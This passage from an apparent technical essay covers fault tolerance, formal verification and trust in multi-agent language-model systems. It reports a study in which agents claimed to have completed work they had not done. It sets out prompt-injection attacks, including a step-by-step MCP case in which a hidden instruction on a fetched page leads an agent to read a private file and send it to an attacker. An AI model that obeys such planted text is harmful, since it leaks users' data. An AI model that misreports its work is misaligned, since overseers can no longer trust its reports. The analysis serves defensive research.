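With four agents, one of them malicious (n = 4, f = 1), each group has three members and any two groups share at least two. At least one of those shared members is honest and votes only once, so the groups can't contradict each other. With three agents (n = 3), each group has two members, and two groups can contradict each other if the only member they share is the malicious agent.

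Tolerating machines that fail only by stopping takes fewer copies of a service than tolerating malicious ones. Liskov (2010), in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explains why 2f + 1 copies are enough when up to f of them may stop. Any two groups of f + 1 copies share a member, and one shared member is sufficient if no copy ever sends false information.

Lamport and colleagues give a protocol for four generals, one of whom is a traitor. The commander sends the order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant relays what it heard to the other two, and each obeys the majority of the three values it holds. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still holds at least two correct values, so it obeys the commander's order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three values, so they make the same choice. This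 takes nine messages. The version for seven generals, two of whom are traitors, takes 156 because the lieutenants also relay what others relayed to them.

Signatures change the result because they stop a traitor from misreporting what someone else said. Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent a "retreat" order from a loyal commander. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants show them to each other, learn that the commander is a traitor, and apply the same fixed rule, such as retreating. With signatures, Lamport and colleagues' algorithm can tolerate any number of traitors.

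Their protocol also needs a way to tell that no more messages are coming, such as a known limit on delays. If agents can be arbitrarily slow, the bound of 3f + 1 remains even with signatures, because a traitor can sign two contradictory votes and two groups may act on them before anyone compares the signatures.

Agreement on a value does not make it true. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply a meaningless reading, and that their protocols then guarantee only that every processor uses the same one. They recommend several separate devices for important inputs, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system. Similarly, four copies of the Filer can agree that the Mailer reported having stopped, even though the Mailer may still be sending.

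The thresholds also presuppose that somebody can count the participants, which fails if one attacker can join under many names.

### Goals that need a trusted party

Enough honest agents can reach Byzantine agreement despite the dishonest ones. But participants cannot achieve some other goals by themselves, however carefully they design the protocol. The standard example is fair exchange, in which Alice and Bob want to swap items online so that either both receive the other's item or neither does.

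Brice, Raskin and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect*, give definitions that make the claim precise. For each agent, the designer lists the outcomes that wrong that agent. In the exchange, an outcome wrongs Alice if she ends up permanently with neither item. An attack by an alliance of agents is then a run in which:

- everyone outside the alliance follows the protocol;
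- the outcome wrongs nobody in the alliance;
- the outcome wrongs somebody outside it.

A protocol is safe if it admits no attack.

Without a third party, no safe protocol completes the exchange. Whoever sends first does not yet have the other item, so the other participant can refuse to send and keep both. If they agree to send at the same moment, either can still refuse. Brice and colleagues also cite an earlier general proof that fairness in the usual strict sense requires a trusted third party.

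Adding a third party solves the problem. Alice and Bob send their items directly, and if nothing arrives in time, either may alert the third party, which then forces the other to send. In the worked example, Alice sends within 7 time units, Bob within 12, and delivery takes at most 6, so an honest exchange finishes within 18 units and the third party never has to act. Brice and colleagues count any outcome that wrongs Alice or Bob as wronging the third party too, which prevents it from joining an alliance against either of them. This clause expresses trust in the third party mathematically. The network needs a similar clause, because if it delivered Bob's item and held Alice's forever, Bob would lose out although Alice had followed the protocol.

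These definitions exclude attackers who would accept being wronged themselves. This restriction strengthens the impossibility result, because the exchange fails even against attackers who look after their own interests, but it weakens a proof of safety, which doesn't cover every X.

Brice and colleagues use the restriction to remove the need for a trusted party when exchanges repeat forever. Alice, Bob and Charlie pass items through one another, and anyone who cheats, or helps someone else cheat, loses all future exchanges, so Charlie gains nothing by helping Alice cheat Bob. For finite models of this kind, an algorithm can decide whether a protocol is safe, in exponential time at worst. But the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who wants to hurt Bob and doesn't mind losing future trade.

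### Taking over a verified program

All these results assume that the agents in H stay honest. But an attacker may try to convert one of them, for example by sending the Filer a malformed file name that makes it run the attacker's code. People keep inventing new techniques of this kind, so a specification that forbade each one by name would never be complete.

In 2026 Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who works on formal verification, argued that it doesn't have to. Almost any useful specification already excludes all of them:

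1. The specification forbids at least one behaviour that a program in the underlying language could produce. Call it BAD.
2. A proof shows that the program meets the specification in every execution, whatever input it receives.
3. Suppose some input let an attacker run arbitrary code inside the program. The attacker could then supply code that does BAD.
4. That execution would violate the specification, which contradicts the proof. So no such input exists.

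Chlipala gives the example of an internet service that adds positive numbers. Its specification might require only that every output be positive, with no mention of security. An attacker who could run arbitrary code could make the service return zero, so proving even this weak requirement rules out such an attack.

The first premise is easy to accept, since a specification that allowed everything would be worthless. The argument depends mostly on the second, that the proof covers the program as the machine actually runs it. A common attack writes past the end of a block of memory, and a proof can't rule out that attack if its model leaves out what lies next to each block. For this reason, Chlipala presents the argument alongside end-to-end verification, which also covers the connections between a system's components.

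The third premise covers arbitrary code but not every lesser kind of control. Suppose a bug let an attacker choose which positive number the adding service returned. The attacker could falsify every sum without violating the weak specification. A specification that required correct sums would exclude this bug, so a more exact specification still gives more protection. Chlipala also acknowledges that a specification may omit a whole kind of behaviour, such as leaking secrets through response times.

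In a multi-agent system, the argument protects P_H from becoming part of X. It does not apply to an agent whose owner installed a malicious program. It also would not have stopped Lowe's attack, in which C deceives B without taking over any agent. In a system that relies on a Byzantine threshold, verifying each agent's code makes it more plausible that at most f agents are malicious, but the protocol must still tolerate those f.

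Chlipala extends the argument to poisoned training data, provided that the learned component is an implementation detail that the specification doesn't mention. The proof must already have ruled out any violation of the specification that an attacker could cause by controlling that component. He excludes systems in which a learned component is central to meeting the specification, because nobody can yet prove in advance that it won't behave unexpectedly. The Reader is such a system if it is a language model whose task is to summarise web pages faithfully. Verified code around the model could stop a page from running a program on the Reader's machine, but it wouldn't stop text on the page from causing the model to write a false summary.

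### Whether the thresholds hold for language-model agents

The theorem behind n ≥ 3f + 1 assumes that each agent either executes the algorithm correctly or may do anything. A language-model agent fits neither description well, since it may follow its instructions on one run and misread them on the next, even without an attacker.

One response is to count every such error as a Byzantine fault, as the essay *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem* does for teams of agents that write software together. It treats an agent that misunderstands the request as a traitor, and argues that the bound will hold however intelligent models become, because the theorem doesn't depend on intelligence. The bound does hold, but better models can still reduce the number of faults. Exceeding the bound also means only that some behaviour of the faulty agents would defeat the protocol,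 not that every run will fail. The essay recommends using tests and verification to turn misunderstandings into visible failures, which are easier to tolerate.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) instead treats model errors as crash faults, arguing that they are incorrect but not adversarial, and concludes that 2f + 1 agents are enough. The analogy is poor because a crashed machine stops responding, while a mistaken model gives a confident wrong answer. The number is still right if a trusted program counts the votes, because f + 1 correct answers outvote f wrong ones. Without a trusted counter, 2f + 1 agents give no protection against an agent that tells different things to different peers.

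Experiments show that prompted agents often fail to agree even when none of them is malicious. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents try to settle on one number between 0 and 50, with no reason to prefer any of them. Of 600 runs without a malicious agent, only 41.6% ended with all agents holding the same value from among their initial proposals. The larger of two models succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Merely telling the larger model that malicious agents might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

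Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones. Agreement became rarer still, but the honest agents seldom settled on a bad value. They mostly ran out of time, so the attack damaged liveness much more than safety. The malicious agents had to send everyone the same message, so they couldn't send the conflicting messages that prevent three generals from reaching agreement when one is a traitor. Both models were also small, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, so the percentages are a poor guide to how the strongest current models would behave.

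In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest agents and an even smaller model. The theory allows up to seven malicious agents in this setting, but the group often failed to agree when there were only two or four. Anand and Pappas note that this doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists, not that a prompted model will carry it out.

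They then placed a classical filter in front of each honest agent, which discards the f highest and f lowest proposals before the model sees them. Agreement rose to 100% in most settings, including one with no malicious agents where the filter allowed for six. The filter even worked beyond the theoretical limit, because the malicious agents pushed towards the ends of the range, where it removes values. These agents didn't know about the filter, and an attacker who did could propose values inside the honest range. The result is good evidence for putting ordinary code between the models, but it is not a proof about P_H ‖ X for every X, because the model still performs the last step in each round.

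Some researchers claim that their designs need fewer honest agents. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, require only that most of the agents writing answers and most of those scoring them be honest. But they also assume signed messages, a known limit on delays, and honest agents whose bad answers follow a known probability distribution.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) goes much further and reports success with six malicious agents out of seven. Its method gives more weight to agents that are more confident. However, the malicious agents seem to have been mainly weaker models, and an agent that is bad at arithmetic is much easier to defend against than one that lies about its confidence. Each task also had only ten questions, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak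 ones wrong.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven agents, one of them adversarial and always reporting full confidence. With every agent connected to every other, the confidence-weighted method reduced the agents' average accuracy on 30 commonsense questions from 69.0% to 14.3%. In the paper's alternative method, each agent scores the answers it receives and ignores what the senders report about themselves. Average accuracy with this method was 69.5%. The paper also proves that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. Because this guarantee concerns scores, a false answer can still pass if it exploits a flaw in the scoring model.

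### Errors that copies of a model share

Shared blind spots matter even more for the choice of f. The theorem does not assume that agents fail independently, since it allows the f traitors to collude. Designers assume independence earlier, when they argue that no more than f agents will fail. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) warns that this assumption is unsafe when several agents use the same family of models, though it attributes the assumption to Byzantine fault tolerance itself.

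For example, suppose each agent errs on 10% of questions. If the errors are independent, the chance that more than one of four agents errs is about 5%, and the chance that more than two of seven err is under 3%. If all the agents are copies of one model and err on the same questions, the chance is 10% however many copies the owner runs. An attacker makes this worse, because a web page that hijacks one copy will probably hijack the others.

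Even modest correlation between voters' errors removes most of the benefit of having more voters. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that the vote share of n voters whose errors have correlation γ is only as stable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. With γ = 0.1, the vote share of a thousand voters is about as stable as that of ten independent ones. The majority vote of a large group may still converge on the truth, provided that the influences the voters share never make each of them more likely to be wrong than right. If those influences sometimes do, adding voters can't push the error rate below the frequency of those cases.

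Measured correlations can be much higher than 0.1. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer didn't always win the vote.

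A designer can measure the correlation and allow for it. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a statistical model to votes from 28 language models on four tasks, and uses it to choose how many votes to require when wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting do different amounts of harm. The copies of the Filer might then have to agree almost unanimously before they open a file, since opening it too early does more harm than a delay. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* also requires the voters to come from different model families, but concedes that these families may share training data and therefore make some of the same errors. Both remedies rely on error rates measured on a sample of questions, and a malicious agent can choose questions very unlike those in the sample.

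## What specifications leave out, alone and when protocols are combined

Every guarantee so far, including those that hold for any malicious X, is a claim that a model M satisfies a formula φ. A proof checker can confirm that claim, but not that φ covers everything the owner cares about or that M includes everything an attacker can do. If the attacker uses something that φ or M leaves out, the salaries still leak even though the proof is correct.

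### Actions that the model does not contain

Barke and Murali describe an email agent whose model has only two kinds of event, reading an email and sending one. The rule is that after reading an email, the agent replies to the sender unless the email came from a no-reply address. If the agent reads an email, leaks a password and then replies, the trace in the model is "read, send", which satisfies the rule. No analysis of the trace can find the leak, because the model has no event for it.

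One remedy they suggest is to forbid everything the specification does not expressly allow. If the agent may only read and reply, any other action is a violation, whether or not the designer thought of it. This catches a leak through a separate action, as long as the system records every action. However, the agent could also put the password in its reply, and replying is allowed. Ruling that out requires a model that describes what messages contain and where the contents came from.

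The best-known real case of an event missing from a specification is an attack on Wi-Fi. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2, then the standard protection for Wi-Fi networks, by attacking a handshake that other researchers had proved secure in 2005. The handshake uses four messages to give a device and an access point a shared session key. The device then encrypts each packet by combining it with pseudorandom bits computed from the key and a packet number.

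No two packets may use the same number under the same key. If a device encrypts packets p₁ and p₂ with the same stream s, an eavesdropper can combine the results by exclusive-or (⊕):

(p₁ ⊕ s) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ s) = p₁ ⊕ p₂

The stream cancels out, so anyone who can guess p₁ can compute p₂. The attack makes the device repeat its packet numbers:

1. The access point sends message 3. The device installs the session key, starts numbering packets from the beginning, and answers with message 4.
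2. The attacker, who relays traffic between the two, blocks message 4.
3. The access point receives no answer and sends message 3 again, as the standard requires.
4. The device installs the same key again and restarts the numbering.

The 2005 proof is still valid. It showed that the session key stays secret and that the two parties confirm each other's identity, and the attack violates neither property. But the model had no event for installing a key, so it could not represent a device installing the same key twice. Assuming a stronger attacker would not have revealed the problem, because the standard Dolev-Yao attacker can already block and replay messages. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a model that includes key installation and packet numbers, and used it to prove that the handshake is secure once devices have suitable countermeasures.

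### Code that the proof does not cover

A model may also leave out the parts of a program that interact with its environment. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems whose code had machine-checked proofs. They reviewed and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients.

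Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. In one of the tool bugs, a prover crash counted as a successful proof. None of the 16 was a mistake in the distributed protocols that the proofs covered, which is strong evidence that the proofs worked.

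An attacker can look for such places. In one of the systems, a client could smuggle extra commands to the server inside an ordinary request because the unverified code that encoded requests had an error. Chlipala's argument against hijacking doesn't cover this attack, because the faulty code lay outside the proof.

### One run with two descriptions

Even when the model contains the right events, somebody must decide how a real run becomes a trace. Barke and Murali show that this decision can determine whether the run satisfies the specification. Their rule is that no agent may acquire a resource r twice without a release in between. A parent agent acquires r and delegates work on it to a sub-agent. When did the parent release r? There are two reasonable ways to log the same run:

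- **Release at the handover:** the parent acquires r, the parent releases r, the sub-agent acquires r, the sub-agent releases r.
- **Release at the end:** the parent acquires r, the sub-agent acquires r, the sub-agent releases r, the parent releases r.

The log that places the release at the handover satisfies the rule, but the one that places it at the end violates it. Barke and Murali conclude that designers should define how runs become traces as carefully as they define the specification.

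The choice matters more if the parent is malicious. A parent that writes its own log can record that it released r at the handover but keep using r, and every check of the log will still pass. The trust assignment must therefore specify both who performs the actions and who writes the log.

Single words in a formula can be just as open to interpretation. Barke and Murali point out that software may have to rely on a fallible model to judge whether a basic condition holds, such as whether food is rotten. In the owner's rule, □(read → □¬send), "read" means opening a confidential file. If a language model decides which files are confidential, an attacker who gets it to classify the salary file as routine can send the salaries without violating the formula.

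### Translating ordinary language into formulas

The owner states the rule in English, and a person or a program has to translate it. A small slip can produce a formula that looks right:

□(read → ○¬send)

Here ○ means "at the next step". The formula forbids a send immediately after a confidential read, but it allows the trace "read, wait, send". A model checker given this formula would approve a Mailer that pauses briefly before leaking the file.

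*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often language models make such mistakes. The models translated descriptions of simple puzzles, such as stacking blocks, into PDDL, a language for giving planning software a starting state and a goal. Many different PDDL files can describe the same puzzle, so the researchers turned each translation and its reference file into graphs and tested whether the graphs matched after renaming objects. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were grammatical and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right puzzle. The best model with extra training for the task, Gemma 2 27B, reached 34.2%.

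Both models date from 2024. Not all their errors were misunderstandings. Models often declared object types that were missing from the supplied puzzle definition, probably because other published versions of the same puzzles include them. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored type declarations.

Dantas and colleagues still used these two figures in 2026 as evidence that specification is the bottleneck for safe agents. They are right that a verifier with the wrong formula can find no violation in an unsafe plan and so give false assurance, but the figures are out of date. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on about 60 Planetarium tasks, with up to two rounds of automatic repair. GPT-5.5 described the right puzzle in 93.2% of cases, or 98.3% when given a worked example first. Claude Opus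 4.7 was right every time, with or without an example.

This doesn't mean translation is solved. Rosa and colleagues note that most of their descriptions are complete and already close to the structure of the PDDL file, unlike what people ordinarily write. On a harder version of PDDL with time and quantities, only 7% to 25% of the newer models' files matched the reference. But that test was much stricter, and a file that fails it may still be correct but written differently from the reference.

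Ordinary users also have no reference to compare with. In the same study, a language model judged whether each translation was faithful. The researchers checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with only 13, though the model was the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini. It had accepted three unfaithful translations and rejected eight faithful ones.

High accuracy per rule may still be too low for security, because an attacker needs only one mistranslated rule that leaves a useful gap. Suppose an owner has 50 rules, and a model translates each correctly with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 are correct is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

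### Five agent protocols checked against their own texts

The protocols through which current agents call tools and delegate work also have gaps. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, examined five of them:

- **Model Context Protocol (MCP)** connects agents to tools, files and online services.
- **Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A)** lets agents delegate tasks to one another.
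- **Agent Network Protocol (ANP)** lets agents find and identify one another on an open network.
- **Agent Communication Protocol** manages agents and their sessions.
- **Agent Client Protocol** connects coding agents to the editors that programmers use.

A protocol's published specification is a document in English. It mostly prescribes what each party does, so it describes the behaviours P₁ to Pₙ more fully than the requirement φ. The researchers' tool, AgentThread, turns it into something a model checker can use:

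1. It extracts the clauses that bear on security, and records whether each says that a party "must", "should" or "may" do something.
2. It compiles the clauses into a model in TLA⁺, a language for describing the states of a system and the steps between them. If a clause has two possible readings, the model contains both.
3. A model checker tests each security requirement separately and produces a trace for every failure.
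4. Where possible, the tool replays the trace against the software kits that developers use to build on the protocol.

The adversary has the powers of the Dolev-Yao attacker and three more. It can plant instructions in web pages, tool outputs and other agents' messages, make false claims about what a tool or agent can do, and pass on more authority than it received.

Of the 55 combinations of 11 requirements and five protocols, ten passed, 35 failed, and ten did not apply or went unchecked. Zheng and colleagues distinguish failures that breach a standard from those that reflect a gap in its design. For example, MCP requires servers to sanitise tool outputs, but its reference software kit did no sanitising, and five test messages with planted instructions passed through unchanged. By contrast, A2A sets no limit on the authority an agent may pass on, so an agent that passes on more than it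 received breaks no rule.

The researchers ran 80 tests on real software, which confirmed 12 of the 35 findings. Some tests ran an attack, while others only established from the source code that a safeguard was missing. Because the researchers chose the 11 requirements themselves, the total shows how far the protocols fall short of that list, not how often deployed agents fail.

### Failures that appear only in combination

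Checking every protocol separately would not be enough even if all of them passed. Suppose the models M₁ and M₂ of two protocols satisfy their own requirements, φ₁ and φ₂. A piece of software B, called a bridge, carries information from one to the other. The owner needs the statement

M₁ ‖ B ‖ M₂ ⊨ φ

Proving φ₁ and φ₂ separately does not prove that the combined system satisfies φ. The requirement φ may concern a sequence of events that starts in one protocol and ends in the other, which neither φ₁ nor φ₂ covers. The bridge B may also deliver inputs to M₂ that the proof of φ₂ assumed would never occur. B then invalidates the proof much as a malicious X would, even if B's programmer meant no harm.

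Zheng and colleagues modelled eight pairings, including MCP with a second copy of MCP, and checked 43 security requirements across them, of which 30 failed. In the pairing of MCP with A2A, for example, the model checker found a trace in which a tool's output carries a planted instruction into the bridge. The bridge then causes an A2A agent to receive more authority than it was originally granted. Neither protocol's log records the whole episode, because the bridge lies outside both.

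Stronger identification does not close such gaps. ANP verifies identities cryptographically, yet when the researchers combined it with MCP and then with A2A, three of four requirements failed each time. An agent with a verified identity can still send a harmful instruction or pass on too much authority.

The failures are more informative than the passes because each failure comes with a concrete trace, whereas each pass covers only runs of at most 12 operations with a handful of agents and messages. The traces show what the protocols permit, which may differ from what a particular language model would do. The researchers tested two of the eight pairings on real software, so the results for the other six apply only to models of the protocols.

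*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026), an earlier study from the same group, found much the same pattern. It reported 33 violations in individual specifications and 20 in five combinations, supported by 42 tests. The later study covered more combinations and ran more tests, so its higher numbers don't show that the protocols got worse.

### From a fetched page to a leaked file

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with an attack that Snyk Labs, a security research group, demonstrated on MCP. A user asks an agent to summarise a web page. The agent can use two MCP servers, one that fetches pages and one that converts files to plain text.

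1. The agent fetches the page, which contains a hidden instruction from the attacker.
2. The instruction enters the language model's context along with the rest of the text.
3. The model follows it and uses the conversion server to read a private file on the user's machine.
4. The model uses the fetching server again, this time to send the contents to an address that the attacker controls.

Every message is well formed, and both servers work as designed. Hardening either server against ordinary bugs would be worthwhile but would leave this route open. The system lacks a rule preventing network content from authorising a later file read and an outgoing transmission.

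None of the components can be responsible for that rule on its own. The fetching server controls network access, the conversion server controls file conversion, the agent's host software selects the tools, and the user interface may ask for consent. Zheng and colleagues examined the documents of four protocols and found that none assigned responsibility for behaviour across a bridge. Of all the security controls they examined, only ANP's identity check was both assigned to a responsible party by the protocol and enforced in its software. In 18 of the 32 gaps, the document named a responsible party but the software kit gave it no mechanism. Anyone who discovers such an attack may therefore be unable to report it to someone who can fix the whole path.

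The last step of the attack also exposes a weakness in the owner's rule for the office assistant. The rule forbids the Mailer to send messages after a confidential read, and in the model the Reader cannot send anything. But fetching a web page sends its address, which can contain data, to whoever runs the site. If the Reader shares a context with the Filer, it can request a page whose address includes the salaries. The proof still holds because the Mailer sends nothing, yet the attacker can read the salaries in the site's visitor log. To prevent this, the owner would have to count a fetch as a send, which would also stop the Reader from working after any confidential read.

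### Harm without any breach of protocol

In the attacks described so far, the attacker either broke the protocol or exploited someone's failure to enforce it. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked whether A2A is safe when every party, including the attacker, is fully compliant. They define a fully compliant party as one that satisfies every "must" and "should" in the specification and switches on every optional safeguard.

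They used language models to extract 929 statements from the specification and reduce them to a model with 37 states and 76 transitions. A vulnerability, as they define it, needs three things: a trace that compliant parties can produce, a security goal stated in the specification that the trace violates, and a missing mechanism that would have prevented it. They found 11, including these:

- Conversations have identifiers but no owners. An authenticated client can use another client's identifier to insert tasks into that client's conversation and read what has accumulated there.
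- Each agent identifies itself only to its immediate neighbour. In a chain of delegations, an intermediary can collect credentials that others forward through it, because agents further along can't tell who made the original request.
- Agents describe their own skills, and nothing verifies the descriptions. A rogue agent can claim expertise, receive confidential data along with a task, and return invented results.

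The language models also reported vulnerabilities that didn't exist. Expert review put the method's precision at 73.3%, so about one in four reports was wrong. The formal model still made a large difference. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the formal model, it proposed nine attacks, and each violated some requirement it had overlooked.

These results show that an agent can comply with a protocol and still behave badly. The earlier difficulty was that a proof assumes every agent follows its prescribed behaviour Pᵢ. In A2A, the stated security goals fail even when every agent does so. Monitoring agents for departures from the protocol would not reveal any of the 11 attacks, because none of them involves a departure.

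A gap in a protocol doesn't always lead to harm, though. Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, followed such attacks to the end of longer tasks. They distinguish a valid message, which has the right format and comes from an authenticated sender, from an authorised one, whose sender also has the authority to bring about its effect. For example, a payment service may send a valid message saying that a payment is approved, although it has no authority to approve payments.

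The adversary was an ordinary participant with one agent and no stolen credentials or special privileges. In 975 pairs of tasks, one malicious and one benign, the study recorded whether the immediate deception worked and whether it changed the final outcome. The deception's success rate was often at least 90%. The share of successful deceptions that changed the final outcome ranged from 7.1% to 100%, because a later agent sometimes asked for evidence of the approval and kept the payment on hold. This caution can protect the owner, but the protocol does not guarantee it.

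### How far verification can reach

Researchers disagree about how ambitious verification should be, given how much models and specifications leave out. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that proofs are the only route to advanced AI with guaranteed safety, and that AI would soon make such proofs practical. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replied that proofs are about symbols and not directly about the world. He added that the AI threats people fear most involve biological and social systems that are too complicated to model, and whose starting state nobody could measure precisely enough.

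Omohundro responds to such objections by arguing that engineers don't need to rule out every physical failure, and can instead bound the probability of failure, limit the damage and make failures hard for an attacker to trigger. A commenter on Dickson's essay called its criticism fairly reasonable against Omohundro and Tegmark's more extreme claims, but objected that it does not cover a separate proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues. That proposal consists of a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier, and it allows guarantees that hold only with a stated probability.

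Dickson's point about symbols is hard to dispute, and the Wi-Fi attack shows that it applies even to purely digital systems. Proofs are still useful, since Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the protocols the proofs covered. Omohundro's answer works better for accidents than for attacks, because any bound on successful attacks depends on an adversary model that may be incomplete.

A separate line of argument concerns computation. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, proves that no procedure for certifying that an AI system pursues its intended goals can have all three of these properties:

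- **Soundness:** it never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Generality:** the certificate covers every possible input.
- **Tractability:** it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

A procedure can combine any two of soundness, speed and coverage of every input. For example, it can be sound and fast if it covers only a limited range of inputs, or it can be fast and cover every input if the owner accepts some risk of a wrong certificate.

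Agarwal gives three independent reasons for the conflict. Checking a neural network on all inputs is computationally hard, finite evidence cannot settle a property of infinitely many inputs, and different internal goals can produce the same observed behaviour. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* summarises the first reason by describing the problem as NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks and undecidable for architectures that can run any program. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time method unless a very widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

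*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that a similar conflict remains even for finite systems, where no verification method can be sound, tractable and complete. A complete method would certify every safe system. A method can still be sound and tractable, but it will sometimes reject a safe system.

These theorems concern worst cases and universal procedures. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* acknowledges that they don't imply every particular system is hard to verify. For example, the model of the owner's rule has four states, and a program can check it instantly. The theorems are still a reason for the owner to choose carefully what to prove. It is routine to prove that a small program closes the network connection after a confidential read, but probably hopeless to prove that the Reader's language model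 will never try to leak a salary.

### When proofs become cheap

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce. That expectation has held up well, and AI systems now write many machine-checked proofs. In an early success in 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a program that verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the AI. However, people had first translated the problems into Lean by hand, so AlphaProof did not decide what to prove.

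Easier proofs would have prevented some of the failures above. Some of the code around Verdi and IronFleet was left unverified partly because verifying it would have taken experts a great deal of time. An AI system that does this work with little human effort could extend the proofs to the network and the disk, and repeat them whenever the code changes.

A proof checker accepts any theorem that has a valid proof, even if the theorem isn't the one the user needed. Given □(read → ○¬send), an AI prover could show that a Mailer that always waits one step after a read before sending satisfies the formula, and Lean would confirm the proof. Someone would still have to notice that the formula forbids sending only at the next step, when the owner meant to forbid it from then on.

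## Trust as an assumption, a measurement and a target of attack

An owner who can't prove that the Mailer will behave may still have months of records of its past behavior. Agents that meet on an open network are often in this position because they can't inspect one another's programs. Researchers have developed many ways to turn such records into a measure of trust. A good record is different from the compliance assumption that a proof needs, though people call both "trust".

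### Three meanings of the word

In a trust assignment, trust is an assumption about who complies. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, for example, divides all participants into correct and faulty ones before the argument starts, without evidence about any of them. Similarly, in access control, a trusted user is simply an authorised one (Jøsang, 2009).

In work on reputation, trust is a numerical estimate of an agent's future behavior, based on its past behavior and updated with each new piece of evidence.

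Trust can also be a judgement that an agent is able and willing to do a particular task. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone developed this view, in which trust is a state of mind of whoever relies on the agent. Stephen Marsh's 1994 thesis, an early attempt to formalise trust for software, also made trust depend on the situation. In Marsh's model, an agent cooperates only if its trust in another agent exceeds a threshold, which rises with perceived risk and falls with the other agent's perceived competence.

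A high estimate of an agent's future conduct does not show that the agent can do a task now, or that it satisfies the assumptions of a proof. Suppose the Mailer has delivered 500 messages without a fault, so the estimate of its future conduct is high. If its network connection is down, the owner should still judge it unable to deliver this morning's message. The proof of the owner's rule also assumes that the Mailer stops sending before it replies to the Filer's notice. If the Filer has never sent a notice, the 500 deliveries are no evidence that this assumption holds.

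### A score from good and bad outcomes

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, gave a widely used way to compute the estimate. Assume that an agent behaves well with some fixed probability p, independently each time. A beta distribution describes what an observer believes about p before seeing any evidence. Its density is proportional to

p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1)

where α and β are positive numbers that the observer chooses. A particular record of v good outcomes and f bad ones has probability p^v (1 − p)^f. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, which gives a new density proportional to

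p^(α+v−1) (1 − p)^(β+f−1)

This is another beta distribution, with α + v in place of α and β + f in place of β. The mean of a beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both, so the estimate is

(α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

With α = β = 1, the observer initially treats every value of p as equally likely, so a stranger scores 1/2. A Mailer with seven good outcomes and one bad one scores 8/10.

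A Mailer with three good outcomes and no bad ones also scores 0.8, although there is less evidence about it. The order of events makes no difference, so a failure yesterday counts the same as a failure last year. The stakes make no difference either, so the score is 0.8 whether the one bad outcome was a late lunch invitation or a leaked salary file. The most serious omission is motive. A fixed p describes an unreliable machine reasonably well, but not an agent that behaves perfectly until it receives the salary file it is waiting for.

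Jøsang and Ismail address two of these omissions by letting feedback on valuable transactions carry more weight and by multiplying old counts by a forgetting factor each time new feedback arrives. With a factor of 0.9, an outcome keeps less than a tenth of its weight after 22 more outcomes. Forgetting makes the score respond faster when an agent changes, but it also helps an offender whose bad acts are old.

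*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) applies the same method to language-model agents but multiplies the weight of each failure. With a multiplier of 3, the score of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.75. The score is deliberately pessimistic, so it underrates honest agents that sometimes fail.

The counts may also be wrong, because somebody has to judge whether an outcome was good. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia et al., 2026) checked the recorded results of five agent configurations on 108 benchmark tasks. Every model had passing runs with no traceable computation behind the answer, and every model sometimes claimed to have completed work when it had not. Between 18% and 46% of tasks changed score band across five runs. A reputation system that accepted such records would add unearned successes to v.

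### How much planned cheating pays

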